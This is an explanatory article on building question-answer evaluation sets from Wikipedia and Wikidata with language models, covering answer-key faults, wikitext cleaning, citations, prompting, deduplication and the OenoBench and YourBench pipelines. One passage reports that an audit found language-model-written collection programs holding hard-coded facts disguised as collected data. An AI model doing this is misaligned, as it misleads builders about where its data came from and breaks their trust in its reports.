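# Generating question-answer evaluation sets from knowledge bases with language models, and checking their quality

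## What is a question-answer evaluation set built from a knowledge base?

A question-answer evaluation set is a collection of questions with known answers that researchers use to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model answers every question, a grader compares its replies with the known answers, and the share it gets right is its score. People used to write most of these questions by hand. Now they often have another language model write them from a knowledge base, which is a store of facts such as the encyclopedia Wikipedia or the database Wikidata.

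The most obvious reason to do this is to save money. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, from a few Wikipedia pages each. Each subject took under five minutes, cost under $2 in computing and needed no human labelling. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) reports that an average run with the most expensive model it used, GPT-4.1, cost about $16, including both writing the test and running it.

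Fixed public tests also become less useful over time. Newer models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them (researchers call this saturation), and the questions end up in the text on which companies train later models. A new set built from a recent document has neither problem yet. For this reason, Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents that had all appeared after 1 March 2025.

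Some subjects also have no good test, and Majurski and Matuszek think it impractical for human experts to write one for every field. Khudov (2026) built a test for wine, *OenoBench*, with 3,266 multiple-choice questions based on 38,104 individual facts that programs had collected from government registers, journals, Wikipedia and Wikidata. The sixteen model set-ups Khudov tested scored between 53% and 84%.

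### The parts of an item

An item consists of at least a question and an answer key, which is the answer a grader counts as correct. A careful builder also includes the evidence (the words in the source that support the key) and an identifier for the source, so that anyone who doubts the key can check it. Shashidhar and colleagues instruct the generator, the model that writes the items, to return a question, an answer and exact quotations from the source.

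Most sets use one of two formats, multiple choice or short answer. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of options, and the wrong options are called distractors. NC State DELTA's *Best Practices for Creating Multiple-Choice Questions*, a guide for university teachers, calls the question the "stem" and the options "alternatives". In a short-answer item, the model writes the answer without seeing any options.

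Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade because a program only has to compare letters, but the correct answer is always among the options shown to the model. A model that guesses at random among four options will get a quarter of the questions right on average, and a model may also recognise an answer it could not have produced itself.

Short-answer questions prevent guessing but are harder to grade. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, found the question "What is the Australian dollar called?" with the answer key "AUD". A grading program that requires an exact match marks "Australian dollar" wrong. The usual solution is an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the reply means the same thing as the key. When a question has several correct answers, the judge needs more grades than right and wrong. *Blind Men and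 the Elephant* (2026) fails any reply that contains no correct answers or at least one wrong answer. Otherwise, a reply is complete if it contains every correct answer and partial if it contains only some of them.

### Two kinds of source

Encyclopedia text is the more familiar source. The *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* holds 7.6 million English articles and comes from Wikimedia Enterprise, the branch of Wikimedia that supplies its content in bulk. It is free to download and was last updated in May 2026. The facts appear in sentences, along with their context, exceptions and doubts. Many articles also have an infobox, a side panel with details such as dates and places.

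A knowledge graph stores facts as triples rather than sentences, each in the form subject, relation, object. Zhang and colleagues define the graph using a set of things it covers, $E$, and a set of relations that can hold between them, $R$. Every triple takes its subject and object from $E$ and its relation from $R$, so the graph is a subset of all the combinations $E \times R \times E$. Wikidata is a knowledge graph that volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia. In testing, an "item" is a question, but the Library Carpentry glossary defines a Wikidata "item" as a person, place or other thing, with a number that begins with Q, and a "property" as a relation, with a number that begins with P.

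Take Josephine Baker, the American-born dancer and singer who became a star in Paris in the 1920s. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Structured Contents Initiative* uses the Wikipedia entry on Baker to show how its data feed works, so the same fact is on view in several forms:

| Where | Baker's birthplace |
|---|---|
| Prose of the entry | Josephine Baker was born Freda Josephine McDonald in St. Louis, Missouri. |
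| Infobox, as editors type it | birth_place = St. Louis, Missouri, U.S. |
| Infobox, as the data feed delivers it | Born: Freda Josephine McDonald June 3, 1906 St. Louis, Missouri, U.S. |
| Wikidata triple | Josephine Baker (Q151972), place of birth (P19), St. Louis |

(The editors' version also has double square brackets around "St. Louis", which make it a link.) The prose is the easiest to quote as evidence. The data feed runs name, date and place together into one string, which someone has to split. The triple is the tidiest, but it omits the context of the fact, including what sort of place a "place of birth" should be. Sometimes even the place name is missing. Carnegie Hall Data Lab's *Josephine Baker* gives the birthplace only as 4407066, its reference number in the place-name database GeoNames.

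Choosing how specific a place to name is a problem for anyone writing an answer key. CityGraph's *place of birth (P19)*, a page on another site with the same numbering, defines the property as the most specific location known, such as a hospital rather than a city. Baker's entry quotes a biography that places the birth in the Female Hospital in St. Louis, so "Female Hospital" would be a better key than "St. Louis" by that definition.

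### One good item and four bad ones

A good item gets round this in its wording:

- Question: In which city was the dancer Josephine Baker born?
- Options: (A) New York City, (B) St. Louis, (C) Little Rock, (D) Paris
- Answer key: B
- Evidence: the prose sentence in the table above
- Source: English Wikipedia, article 255083, revision of 10 October 2026

"In which city" rules out Missouri, the United States and the hospital as answers. "The dancer" distinguishes Josephine Baker from others with the same name, such as the physician Sara Josephine Baker. The distractors all come from the dancer's entry. She danced in New York and died in Paris, and her mother grew up with an adoptive family from Little Rock. Without the options, the same question works as a short-answer item with "St. Louis" as the key.

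Here are four items from the same entry that a generator could easily write and that nobody should use.

| Question | Answer key | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| In which revue did Josephine Baker first wear the banana skirt? | *Un vent de folie* | The key is wrong |
| In which year did Josephine Baker marry? | 1937 | The question is ambiguous |
| From which husband did Josephine Baker take the surname Baker? | William Baker | The question contains its answer |
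| How many bananas were on the skirt in *La Folie du jour*? | 16 | The answer is not in the source |

The opening paragraphs of the entry mention the banana skirt alongside *Un vent de folie*, a revue of 1927. The entry explains only much further down that Baker first wore the skirt in 1926, in *La Folie du jour*. A generator given only the opening paragraphs could well produce this key, and a checker given the same paragraphs might well pass it. Zhang and colleagues found a cruder error in the question "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", whose key is 2005, a year rather than a place. Keys also become outdated. Another question in the same set asks who is president of Peru "now", and the key is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

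Josephine Baker married in 1919, 1921, 1937 and 1947, so if the answer key to "When did Josephine Baker marry?" omits 1947, a model that gives that year is right but marked wrong. Evaluation writers can fix this by narrowing the question, for example to her marriage to the industrialist Jean Lion, or by listing all four years in the key. Zhang and colleagues give an example that changing the key can't fix, "What does George Wilson do for a living?", because the name belongs to several athletes, a character in *The Great Gatsby* and a neighbour in a comic strip.

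The surname question is the hardest of the four to catch, because its key is correct and the evidence is in the entry. But a model with no information about Baker could still pick William Baker from a list with Willie Wells, Jean Lion and Jo Bouillon. This is a form of leakage, which is any route to the right answer that bypasses the ability being tested.

The entry's sentence on that revue mentions the skirt but not the number of bananas, 16. The number may be right, but the generator would have either drawn it from training or made it up, and nobody can tell which from the source. An item is grounded only if the passage it cites supports the answer key. To keep out ungrounded facts, Khudov's wine test lets language models rephrase and audit facts but never supply them, and every fact carries the address of the page it came from.

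A subtler version is "Who was Josephine Baker's father?" with the answer key "Eddie Carson". The entry gives this name only as a claim by Baker's official website, and it also gives the view of a biographer who had searched for decades without identifying the father. A check that only looked for the words "Eddie Carson" in the entry would pass the question, even though the entry doesn't settle the answer.

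These faults also occur in question sets made without language models. Zhang and colleagues examined samples from 16 sets of questions about knowledge graphs, many of them written by human annotators or generated from fixed templates, and judged only 57% of the answers correct on average.

### With the source or without it

The same questions can be used in a closed-book test, where the model gets only the question and has to answer from what it retained in training, or in an open-book test, where it also gets the source or some means of searching it. *A-VERT* (2025) describes open-book tests as aimed at reading comprehension and inference, and closed-book tests as a way to draw out what a model learned in training.

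A question can work in a test that supplies the source passage and be useless in one that doesn't. Suppose a generator reads the passage on Baker's Paris opening in October 1925 and writes the question "How old was she at the time?" The answer is 19, but without the passage there is no way to tell who "she" is. Majurski and Matuszek found this problem in older reading-comprehension sets, which had questions like "What day was the game played on?" They had a model rewrite such questions so that they stood alone (the new version of this one named Super Bowl 50 and the stadium), and then checked that the rewriting had not changed the questions too much.

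The birthplace item has the opposite weakness. It works closed-book, but it is a poor test of whether a model can use a source, because Baker is famous and the model may be able to answer without it. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in FreebaseQA, one of the sets they audited, which is meant for systems that look up answers in a knowledge graph. GPT-4o got 90% of it right without a graph, so a system with a broken lookup could still do very well on it.

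Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, makes the general point that a correct open-book answer does not show whether it came from the source or from memory. The remedy is to run the same items several ways: with no source, with the full source, and with only the passages that matter. Call the three scores $S_{no}$, $S_{full}$ and $S_{oracle}$. The share of the possible benefit that the model actually got out of the full source is then

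$$\frac{S_{full} - S_{no}}{S_{oracle} - S_{no}}$$

Say two models both score 0.60 with the full source and 0.90 with just the right passages, but without any source one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The first has recovered 0.50 out of a possible 0.80, or 63%, and the second 0.10 out of 0.40, or 25%. Their open-book scores are identical. (If the right passages do not help at all, the ratio means nothing, and Xia leaves such cases out of it.)

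People also do much better when they can look up the answer. In *EMemBench* (2026), human players answered the same questions about a game twice, and got 23.2% right from memory and 65.6% with the record in front of them. In *NanoKnow* (2026), models of different sizes all did better when given a passage, and the smaller ones improved most. They also did better with the original paragraph behind a question than with another passage that contained the answer. This matters for generated sets because each item comes with its original paragraph. Giving the model that paragraph makes an open-book test much easier than having the model find it among millions of articles.

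### From the source to the finished test

Builders differ in the details, but most go through something like these steps:

1. Choose the source and record its version. When Wikimedia Enterprise pulled its copy of the Baker entry on 14 October 2026, the last edit was four days old.
2. Clean the source. Strip out the markup, and keep the facts in infoboxes and tables.
3. Divide the text into chunks, passages that the generator gets one at a time. With a knowledge graph, collect the triples around a chosen person or thing instead.
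4. Prompt the generator for the question, the key, the evidence and any distractors, in JSON, a text format that programs can read.
5. Check that the evidence really is in the source. With a knowledge graph, run a query and compare the result with the key.
6. Remove duplicates and faulty items, using LLM judges, human readers or both.
7. Run the models on what is left, and compare their scores with those on a human-written set if there is one.

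## How is an encyclopedia entry turned into clean text without losing facts?

Wikipedia's editors write in wikitext, a markup language that uses punctuation for formatting. For example, two apostrophes on either side of a phrase put it in italics, and equals signs around a line make it a heading. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, converts the wikitext into HTML, the language of web pages, and most readers see only the result. Someone building a test wants plain sentences that a generator can read and quote, with every name, date and number still in them, and keeping those details is harder than producing plain sentences.

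### Why wikitext is hard to parse

Kubeša and Straka (2023), in *DaMuEL*, cleaned Wikipedia in 53 languages for programs that match names in a text to Wikidata. They found that wikitext has no formal standard, that its markup can differ between languages, and that editors make mistakes in it. MediaWiki tolerates many of those mistakes, so an editor may not notice an unclosed table at the end of an entry. A program that looks for the closing mark, however, can treat whatever comes next as part of the table. Škorić and Palma (2026), in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora*, add the missing marks before they parse any tables.

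Templates cause most of the trouble in extracting clean text. An editor types a template's name and some inputs between double curly brackets, and MediaWiki replaces them with finished text when it displays the page. MediaWiki also has parser functions, built-in instructions that can, for instance, show a phrase only if an editor has filled in a certain field. Barham, May and Van Durme (2025), who parsed Wikipedia in 50 languages for *MegaWika 2*, point out that templates can contain other templates to any depth, use conditions and loops, and run programs written in the language Lua.

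An infobox is a template, usually with smaller templates inside it. Josephine Baker's lists her marriages in the form "Willie Wells (m. 1919; div. 1919)", which Wikipedia's marriage template generates from a name and two years. It gives her death as "April 12, 1975 (aged 68)". If it uses the usual template for this, which calculates the age from the dates of birth and death, the number 68 appears nowhere in the wikitext.

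Finding the infoboxes takes work because their names vary. Most English names start with "Infobox", but in Wikimedia Enterprise's *Structured Wikipedia* (2026), the infobox in the entry "1113 in Italy" is named "Year in Italy". Other languages have their own conventions, so Barham and colleagues compiled lists of infobox names for each language, partly by hand.

In *DBpedia NIF* (2018), Dojchinovski, Hernandez and colleagues concluded that only MediaWiki itself could handle every template and Lua script. This still seems roughly true. In 2025, Barham and colleagues left infoboxes and tables as raw wikitext and listed a trial of the official parser as future work.

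### One measurement, before and after cleaning

Wikipedia has a template, "convert", that shows a measurement in two units. Suppose an editor types this sentence:

```
The tank carried a {{convert|37|mm|in|abbr=on}} gun and had a crew of four.<ref>Field manual, p. 12</ref>
```

Readers see "The tank carried a 37 mm (1.5 in) gun and had a crew of four", with a small footnote number at the end. A cleaning program can get this wrong in several ways:

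- If it deletes templates, the result is "The tank carried a gun and had a crew of four."
- If it deletes only the brackets, the result is "The tank carried a convert|37|mm|in|abbr=on gun and had a crew of four."
- If it deletes the reference tags but not what is between them, the sentence ends "a crew of four.Field manual, p. 12".

The worst of these errors leaves a sentence that still reads correctly. Neither a spelling check nor a quick read will catch that "The tank carried a gun" has lost the gun's calibre. A question about the calibre would then be ungrounded, like the earlier one about the number of bananas.

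Deleting templates would remove many measurements. Göpfert, Kuckertz and colleagues (2025), in *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements*, collected over 1.2 million quantities by finding convert templates in English-language Wikipedia. These templates hold more quantities than that, because the researchers discarded most sentences that contained other numbers.

They avoided the loss by running the convert template's Lua program themselves, outside MediaWiki. This left some errors in the text, such as "(;)" and "3.1 metres metres", which they corrected across the whole dataset. They then checked 100 examples by hand and found all of them correct. So templates can be expanded reliably, at least one well-understood template at a time.

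For variety, they showed each quantity in its original unit 47.5% of the time, in the converted unit 47.5% of the time and in both units 5% of the time. That makes sense for training data, but a test builder shouldn't copy the method exactly, because a test item needs to quote its source. A reader who looked up "a 1.5 in gun" would not find those words on the page.

The converted figure also makes a bad answer key because it may be rounded. If the editor typed "37 mm" and the key uses the conversion, "1.5 in", a strict grader could mark "37 mm" wrong, since 1.5 inches is 38.1 mm. It is safer to use the unit that the editor typed and accept the other as an alternative.

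### Three places to start

A builder can start from the wikitext, from the HTML that MediaWiki makes out of it, or from JSON that someone else has already parsed. Hugging Face's *FineWiki*, from a company that hosts datasets and models, is the result of parsing HTML. It has 61.6 million pages in 325 languages, as they stood in August 2025. The Structured Contents dataset, which Wikimedia Enterprise updated in May 2026, is ready-parsed JSON and covers French as well as English, with 10,468,881 articles in all. The projects differ in what they do with the parts of an entry that aren't ordinary sentences:

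| Project and starting point | Templates in sentences | Infoboxes | Tables | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeša and Straka, wikitext | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Škorić and Palma, wikitext | Deleted, with a few exceptions | Deleted | Flattened into plain text | Deleted |
| Barham and colleagues, wikitext | Not expanded | Raw wikitext | Raw wikitext | Kept, with their positions |
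| Hugging Face, HTML | Expanded | Labelled fields | Kept | Deleted |
| Wikimedia Enterprise, JSON | Expanded | Labelled fields | Kept if the layout is regular | Kept, with links to the text |

The three wikitext projects all use mwparserfromhell, a Python library that splits wikitext into text, links, templates and tags. It doesn't expand the templates, so each project has to decide what to do with them. Škorić and Palma first remove the simplest markup with regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "anything between these two tags". They then delete all templates except those on a short list, most of which hold poems and quotations.

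These choices were reasonable for the projects' purposes. Škorić and Palma were collecting natural prose to train language models on, and Kubeša and Straka needed sentences with names in them. Neither purpose suffers much if the text loses a detail such as a gun's calibre. Kubeša and Straka note that templates may hold valuable information such as units, and they record where they have deleted a list or table. That practice is worth copying because it lets someone building an evaluation set skip the damaged passages.

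*TempEL* (Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues, 2023) used regular expressions for the easy markup and sent the difficult cases, including some templates, to MediaWiki's API. This mixed method is slow for all of Wikipedia but not for a test built from a few hundred entries.

The wikimedia/wikipedia dataset, an older ready-made text set that Wikimedia published in 2023, needs the most caution. Wikimedia describes it as cleaned articles without markup or "unwanted sections" such as references. According to Hugging Face, it also lacks all tables and mathematics. An entry that consists mainly of a medal table would be reduced to little more than its introduction, and a physics entry could contain a sentence like "The energy is given by , where m is the mass".

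Hugging Face chose HTML because MediaWiki has already expanded the templates in it. But a web page also contains menus, navigation boxes, warning messages and a table of contents, which a program has to recognise and remove. These look different in each language. Dojchinovski and colleagues used lists of page elements to find, remove or replace, and asked volunteers to write the lists for individual languages. Hugging Face warns that these differences may make its own extraction work less well in some languages.

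FineWiki also leaves out some whole pages, which is mostly helpful. It has 6.6 million English pages, about a million fewer than Structured Contents. Part of the gap is probably growth over nine months, but Hugging Face also removed very short pages without an infobox and disambiguation pages, which only list the things a name can refer to. *Structured Wikipedia* still has a row whose entire summary is "12E may refer to:", which isn't useful for generating questions.

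The ready-parsed JSON preserves the most information, but the parser makes mistakes. In *Structured Wikipedia*, the infobox for a spring in Azerbaijan has the heading "Native name Xan qızı bulağı (Azerbaijani)", which merges the label with the name itself. A program looking for a field called "Native name" would not find it.

According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Unlock Wikipedia Tables as Structured JSON*, each table gets a quality score based on how regular its layout is, and the dataset leaves out tables that score below 0.5. The dataset still includes more than 70% of content tables in the most heavily tested languages. A builder can tell which tables were left out because their identifiers and scores remain in the entry. The parser doesn't yet handle tables inside infoboxes or cells that contain images and links.

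A table can get a high score and still not make sense on its own. In the entry on Scottish district rugby in 1912–13, for example, the parser put the date of a match between Glasgow and Edinburgh in one table and the teams and result (6–13) in another, and gave both tables the top score of 1. A generator given only the second table would not have the date of the match, although a reader of the web page could see it at once.

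For English or French entries, the JSON is still the best place to start, since it is the only one of the three that keeps both readable tables and footnotes. For other languages, Wikimedia Enterprise delivers single entries in the same format on request. A free account allows up to 50,000 requests a month, far more than most tests need. FineWiki is a good alternative for anyone who needs many languages in bulk and can do without the footnotes.

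### Footnotes and reference lists

Footnote markers can garble facts if they stay in the text. Baker's entry mentions her marriage to Jean Lion "in 1937", followed by a full stop and footnote 7. If a program removes the square brackets but not the number, the sentence ends "in 1937.7". Reference lists cause a worse problem, because a generator that gets one as a chunk may write questions about publishers and page numbers.

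Footnote markers are best removed by finding their tags in the wikitext or HTML, before they become ordinary characters. Deleting everything in square brackets can also delete facts, because editors use square brackets inside quotations. In the Baker entry, an interview from 1974 includes the line "Oh yes, [Bricktop] was there as well", about another American performer in Paris. Deleting the brackets and their contents leaves "Oh yes, was there as well", which no longer identifies who was there.

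Footnotes are also the only thing that connects a sentence in Wikipedia to its evidence, so they are worth keeping outside the text. A program can do this in four steps:

1. Read through the sentence and copy its words, but not its footnotes.
2. At each footnote, write down its identifier and the number of characters copied so far.
3. Save the full reference in a separate list, under the same identifier.
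4. Do any further tidying, such as removing double spaces, before counting characters, or the positions will be wrong.

For the sentence about Baker's birthplace, the result looks like this:

```
{"text": "Josephine Baker was born Freda Josephine McDonald in St. Louis, Missouri.",
 "citations": [{"position": 73, "reference": "FOOTNOTEBakerChase199316"},
               {"position": 73, "reference": "bm"},
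               {"position": 73, "reference": "va"}]}
```

The sentence is 73 characters long, so all three footnotes come straight after the full stop. The generator gets only the text, and the builder can use the identifiers later, for example to look up the cited documents.

Barham and colleagues store citations in nearly this way, and their English collection has 74 million. But their program misses some styles of footnote, including "sfn", a template for short references to books. The first identifier above has the form that sfn produces, and it points to page 16 of a 1993 biography of Baker. Their method would probably miss this footnote and record the other two.

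The September 2024 version of Wikimedia Enterprise's *Dataset Card for Wikimedia Structured Wikipedia* describes entries with their references removed. The May 2026 version restores them, each with an identifier that links it to the text. The references vary in detail, though. One has an author, publisher and page number in labelled fields, while another has only a book number under the label "1". The dataset also gives references as readers see them, so a builder should save that wording along with the fields.

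"Citation needed" notes, which editors attach to claims that lack a source, also need separate treatment. Baker's entry has one on the story that her pet cheetah, Chiquita, often escaped into the orchestra pit and terrorised the musicians. This is the sort of detail a generator would choose for a question, and without the warning the claim looks as well supported as any other. Barham and colleagues save these warnings with their positions, so a builder could exclude or check the marked sentences.

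Cleaning can also remove explanatory notes. Baker's entry attaches the same note, b, to her divorces from Willie Wells and William Baker. Notes like this can qualify the sentence they belong to, and a program that deletes the notes section, as FineWiki's does, deletes the qualification too. A cautious builder would avoid writing questions about sentences with notes, or would give the generator the note along with the sentence.

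### Checking the cleaned text

A few simple tests will catch most of the damage:

- Empty brackets. Search for "()", "(;)" and brackets that start with a comma or semicolon. The Baker entry opens with her birth name and dates in brackets, and if a program deletes the template that editors normally use for "née McDonald", the brackets start with a semicolon and her birth name is gone.
- Missing numbers. List the numbers in each paragraph of the web page and look for any that the cleaned text lacks. Apart from footnote numbers, there shouldn't be any. This is the only test here that would catch the tank's missing calibre.
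- Leftover markup. Search for curly brackets, vertical bars and the word "ref" next to an angle bracket. Search the saved references as well. The identifier of one footnote in Baker's entry contains the name of a maintenance category and a string of HTML.
- Broken tables. Check that each row has as many cells as the header. Then read a few, because a table can pass and still be confusing. The results table for the Greek election of 1933 has two columns headed "Party", and the first is empty in every row that *Structured Wikipedia* shows.
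- Orphaned pronouns. After dividing the text into chunks, look for any that open with "he", "she", "it" or "they". One sentence in Baker's entry begins "She soon left him". Putting the title of the entry at the top of the chunk explains "she" but not "him", who is William Baker, named in the sentence before. Letting each chunk repeat the last sentence or two of the previous one would solve that.

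It also helps to read the entries most likely to be wrong, not just a random sample. Zaporojets and colleagues checked the hundred entries whose wording had changed most between yearly versions and found no obvious errors. To check cleaning in a similar way, one can compare the length of each cleaned entry with the size of its web page, which FineWiki records, and read the entries that shrank the most first.

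### Saving the revision and the licence

MediaWiki saves each edit to a Wikipedia entry as a new revision with its own number. English Wikipedia gets an edit every six seconds on average, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, so the text that supports an answer key may be gone by the time someone questions it. Anyone with the revision number can open that version of the entry. Dojchinovski and colleagues save a link to the exact revision for this reason, and FineWiki and Structured Contents both include the number.

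The latest revision isn't always the best one to use. Zaporojets and colleagues found many entries with errors or vandalism in their early tests. They noticed that other editors or automatic programs usually undo vandalism quickly, so for each year they took the December version that had lasted longest before the next edit. Structured Contents also includes a machine-learning model's score for how likely editors are to reverse the revision.

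The revision number alone isn't quite enough to reproduce the text. MediaWiki displays old revisions using the current versions of templates, so an infobox or a converted measurement can look different from how it did at the time. Builders should therefore save the cleaned text, along with the version of the program that cleaned it.

The licence matters once a builder publishes the test. Wikipedia's text is available under CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets people reuse it if they credit the source, state what they changed and publish any adaptation under the same terms. Hugging Face treats FineWiki as an adaptation and publishes it under that licence. A test that includes quotations from Wikipedia as evidence should use the same licence. A bare question like "In which city was the dancer Josephine Baker born?" may not count as an adaptation, since copyright doesn't generally protect facts.

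*Structured Wikipedia* asks people who reuse its contents to name the Wikipedia edition, entry and licence, link to the entry, and say whether they changed the text. It also warns that images and other linked files may have different licences. These details are easy to copy from the dataset during processing, but tedious to reconstruct afterwards for several thousand items.

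## How is a model prompted to write questions and answers from a text?

The simplest method is to paste a passage of clean text into a prompt and ask for questions about it. *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this method with Wikipedia passages. The questions often referred to the passage, assumed the reader had just read it, or had no standard answer.

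The researchers then told the models to write self-contained short-answer questions, name people and things directly, and avoid pronouns. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each wrote 1,024 questions with this prompt. About 29% of GPT-4o's questions and 44% of Llama's still asked for a description, compared with 3% or less in two sets written by people. Even after the researchers shortened the answers as far as they could without losing quality, the answers averaged 8 words for GPT-4o's questions and 20 for Llama's, compared with 2 in the human-written sets. A question like "How did Josephine Baker change the French music hall?" would suit an essay, but it has no definite answer that a grader can compare a reply with.

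### YourBench, step by step

Shashidhar and colleagues published the main prompts of YourBench, their system for turning documents into tests. They describe the ideal question set $Q$ as the one with the lowest value of

$$\alpha\,|Q| + \beta\,L_{uncov}(Q) + \gamma\,L_{unif}(Q)$$

The first term counts the questions, the second grows with the amount of source text that no question covers, and the third grows when the questions resemble each other. The Greek letters weight the terms. Every question must be answerable from the source. Nobody can compute this for every possible question about a document, so YourBench approximates it in steps.

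It starts by dividing the document into chunks. It computes an embedding for every sentence, which is a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares each sentence $s_i$ with the next by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, $e_i$ and $e_{i+1}$:

$$\text{sim}(s_i, s_{i+1}) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_{i+1}}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}\rVert}$$

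A similarity near 1 means that the two sentences say almost the same thing, and a similarity near 0 means that they have little in common. Once a chunk has passed a minimum length, it ends when the similarity drops below a threshold, which indicates a change of subject, or when the next sentence would make the chunk too long.

Splitting a long document into chunks stops the generator from skipping parts of it, but also removes context, and a table may mean nothing without the page around it. So a model (DeepSeek-V3) first summarises the whole document, usually in three to five sentences, and the summary goes into the prompt with each chunk. A summary of the Baker entry probably wouldn't mention William Baker, so the chunks should still overlap.

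The generator's prompt contains the title, the summary, one chunk and any special wishes of the builder. Shashidhar and colleagues tell the model to analyse the chunk first, write as many questions as the content deserves, and write none if the chunk is only menus or advertising. They offer ten types of question:

- factual, true-false, clarification and conceptual
- analytical, application-based and open-ended
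- counterfactual, edge-case and false-premise (a question that assumes something untrue)

The model returns each item as JSON, with its reasoning, the question type, a difficulty from 1 to 10 and the supporting quotations.

Many questions of these types have no single right answer. This matters less in YourBench because its LLM judges normally compare two models' replies and pick the one closer to the reference answer. A list limited to factual questions would work better for marking replies right or wrong.

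The labels on generated questions may also be wrong. YourBench produces "multi-hop" questions, which are supposed to combine facts from different parts of a document. It joins several randomly chosen chunks and asks the model for questions that connect them, but the chunks may have no interesting connection. One multi-hop question in the paper asks when the US Senate would vote on ending debate on five nominations, and a single sentence of the source answers it.

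The difficulty ratings are no more reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 6 out of 10 to a question about how a scholarship committee would contact applicants, though the source says it will use email. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 2 out of 10 to a question about how many children a woman had, which is just as easy to look up. Khudov had Gemini Pro re-rate the difficulty of 3,670 wine questions and changed the label on 1,259 of them, which raised the share of questions in the top two of four levels from 14% to 51%. The new labels did partly reflect difficulty, since the tested models averaged 94% on the easiest level and 59% on the hardest. Running a few models on the questions and seeing which questions they miss is still a safer way to judge difficulty.

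YourBench sends the same chunks to several generators and pools the results, because models tend to write different kinds of questions. Human annotators judged 96% of o3-mini's questions valid, the highest share of any model, but its questions were also the least diverse. Shashidhar and colleagues scored diversity from 0 to 1 by combining how far apart the questions' embeddings are with how evenly the questions spread over different subjects. o3-mini scored 0.26, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.93 with 81% of its questions valid, and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.90 with 90% valid.

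Using several generators also limits the effect of any one model's habits, but doesn't eliminate it. Khudov used five and capped each at 21% of the questions. The Claude models scored 9 to 10 percentage points higher on questions that Claude had written than on the rest, while Google's models scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions they had written.

### Removing near-duplicates

Several generators working on overlapping chunks will produce many of the same questions. After a program has checked that the quotations come from the chunk, YourBench embeds each question and groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together and leaves isolated points ungrouped. Questions count as close if their cosine similarity is above 0.9. YourBench keeps one question from each group, for instance the most central one, and weights it by the size of the group. Isolated questions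 get a weight of 1.

Suppose the generators produce six questions about Baker, and four of them ask where she was born. YourBench would keep three questions, with weights of 4, 1 and 1. In a test marked right or wrong, a model's score would be

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of question $k$ and $x_k$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that knew only the birthplace would score 4/6, or 67%. Without the weights it would score 1/3.

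Shashidhar and colleagues use the weights to approximate the score on the full set before deduplication, on the theory that generator models produce more questions about more important things. But a fact can also come up often because it is easy to ask about, or because two chunks overlap. Equal weights seem fairer for testing how much a model knows about a subject, and they are easier to explain.

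The threshold can also merge questions that have similar wording but different answers. "In which year did Josephine Baker marry Jean Lion?" and "In which year did Josephine Baker marry Jo Bouillon?" differ by one name, so their embeddings may well be more than 0.9 similar, although the answers are 1937 and 1947. YourBench compares only the questions. Comparing the answer keys as well would keep both. DBSCAN can also group two quite different questions because each resembles a third. The largest groups are worth reading before anything is deleted.

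### Starting from topics or from facts

Majurski and Matuszek deal with repetition before the model writes any questions. They use the document's sections as chunks. For each chunk, the model first lists the topics that would make good, difficult questions for an expert. It then gets the chunk again with one topic at a time, and writes a question, an answer and a justification of the answer for each. This gave 210 and 194 questions from two academic papers and 235 from a US government report, with each document divided into roughly 30 chunks.

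The list of topics keeps the model from asking only about the most obvious fact in a passage. Most generators wrote questions about as varied as the human-written ones, though GPT-4.1's were less varied. Majurski and Matuszek also tried clustering the topics by their embeddings to remove duplicates, but found no satisfying improvement. Topics recurred in different chunks, but the questions about them differed.

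The justification never appears in the test. It is meant to keep the model from writing wrong answers, and it can do this best if the model writes it before the answer, because a model produces text in order and can't go back. YourBench's format puts the reasoning first.

Majurski and Matuszek's method has two weaknesses that a prompt can address. Some generators, o4-mini in particular, added facts from their training to those in the chunk. Others wrote very long questions. The models had been told to include everything needed to make a question clear, and some added so much detail that the question became easier to answer. GPT-4.1 mini's questions were so easy that every tested model scored close to 100%.

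Khudov goes further and breaks the source into single facts before any model writes a question. For *OenoBench*, programs collected the 38,104 facts in five stages:

1. Split each page into sentences, and split again at words such as "and" or "but" if both halves have a verb. "Josephine Baker danced in New York and died in Paris" would become two facts.
2. Replace pronouns with names. If "it", "this" or "that" can't be resolved, drop the sentence.
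3. Sort the facts into six subject areas, such as grape varieties and winemaking, and drop any that fit none of them.
4. Drop anything shorter than 5 words or longer than 50, or without a verb.
5. Drop facts that are off the topic, such as one about Austria on a list about Bordeaux.

The programs store each fact as a paraphrase, along with the source's web address, the time of collection and a grade for the source's authority. About 20% of the facts come from official registers, 77% from sources such as Wikipedia, Wikidata and journals, and the rest from less authoritative collections.

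Even with this design, an audit in April 2026 found that 19 of the 35 collecting programs contained hard-coded facts that a language model had written, disguised as collected data. Khudov rebuilt all 19 to use live sources. Someone who checked only the facts could easily miss this, since an invented fact can look real and may even be true, so it is important to read the programs too.

The models then turn the facts into questions. Khudov used five strategies:

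| Strategy | What the question is made from | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fact to question | One fact | 58.4% |
| Distractor mining | One fact and three things that people might confuse with the answer | 12.4% |
| Template | One of 45 fixed sentence patterns, which a program fills in | 11.9% |
| Scenario | Three to five related facts, turned into a practical problem that needs all of them | 9.8% |
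| Comparison | Two related facts, such as facts about two Burgundy vineyards | 7.5% |

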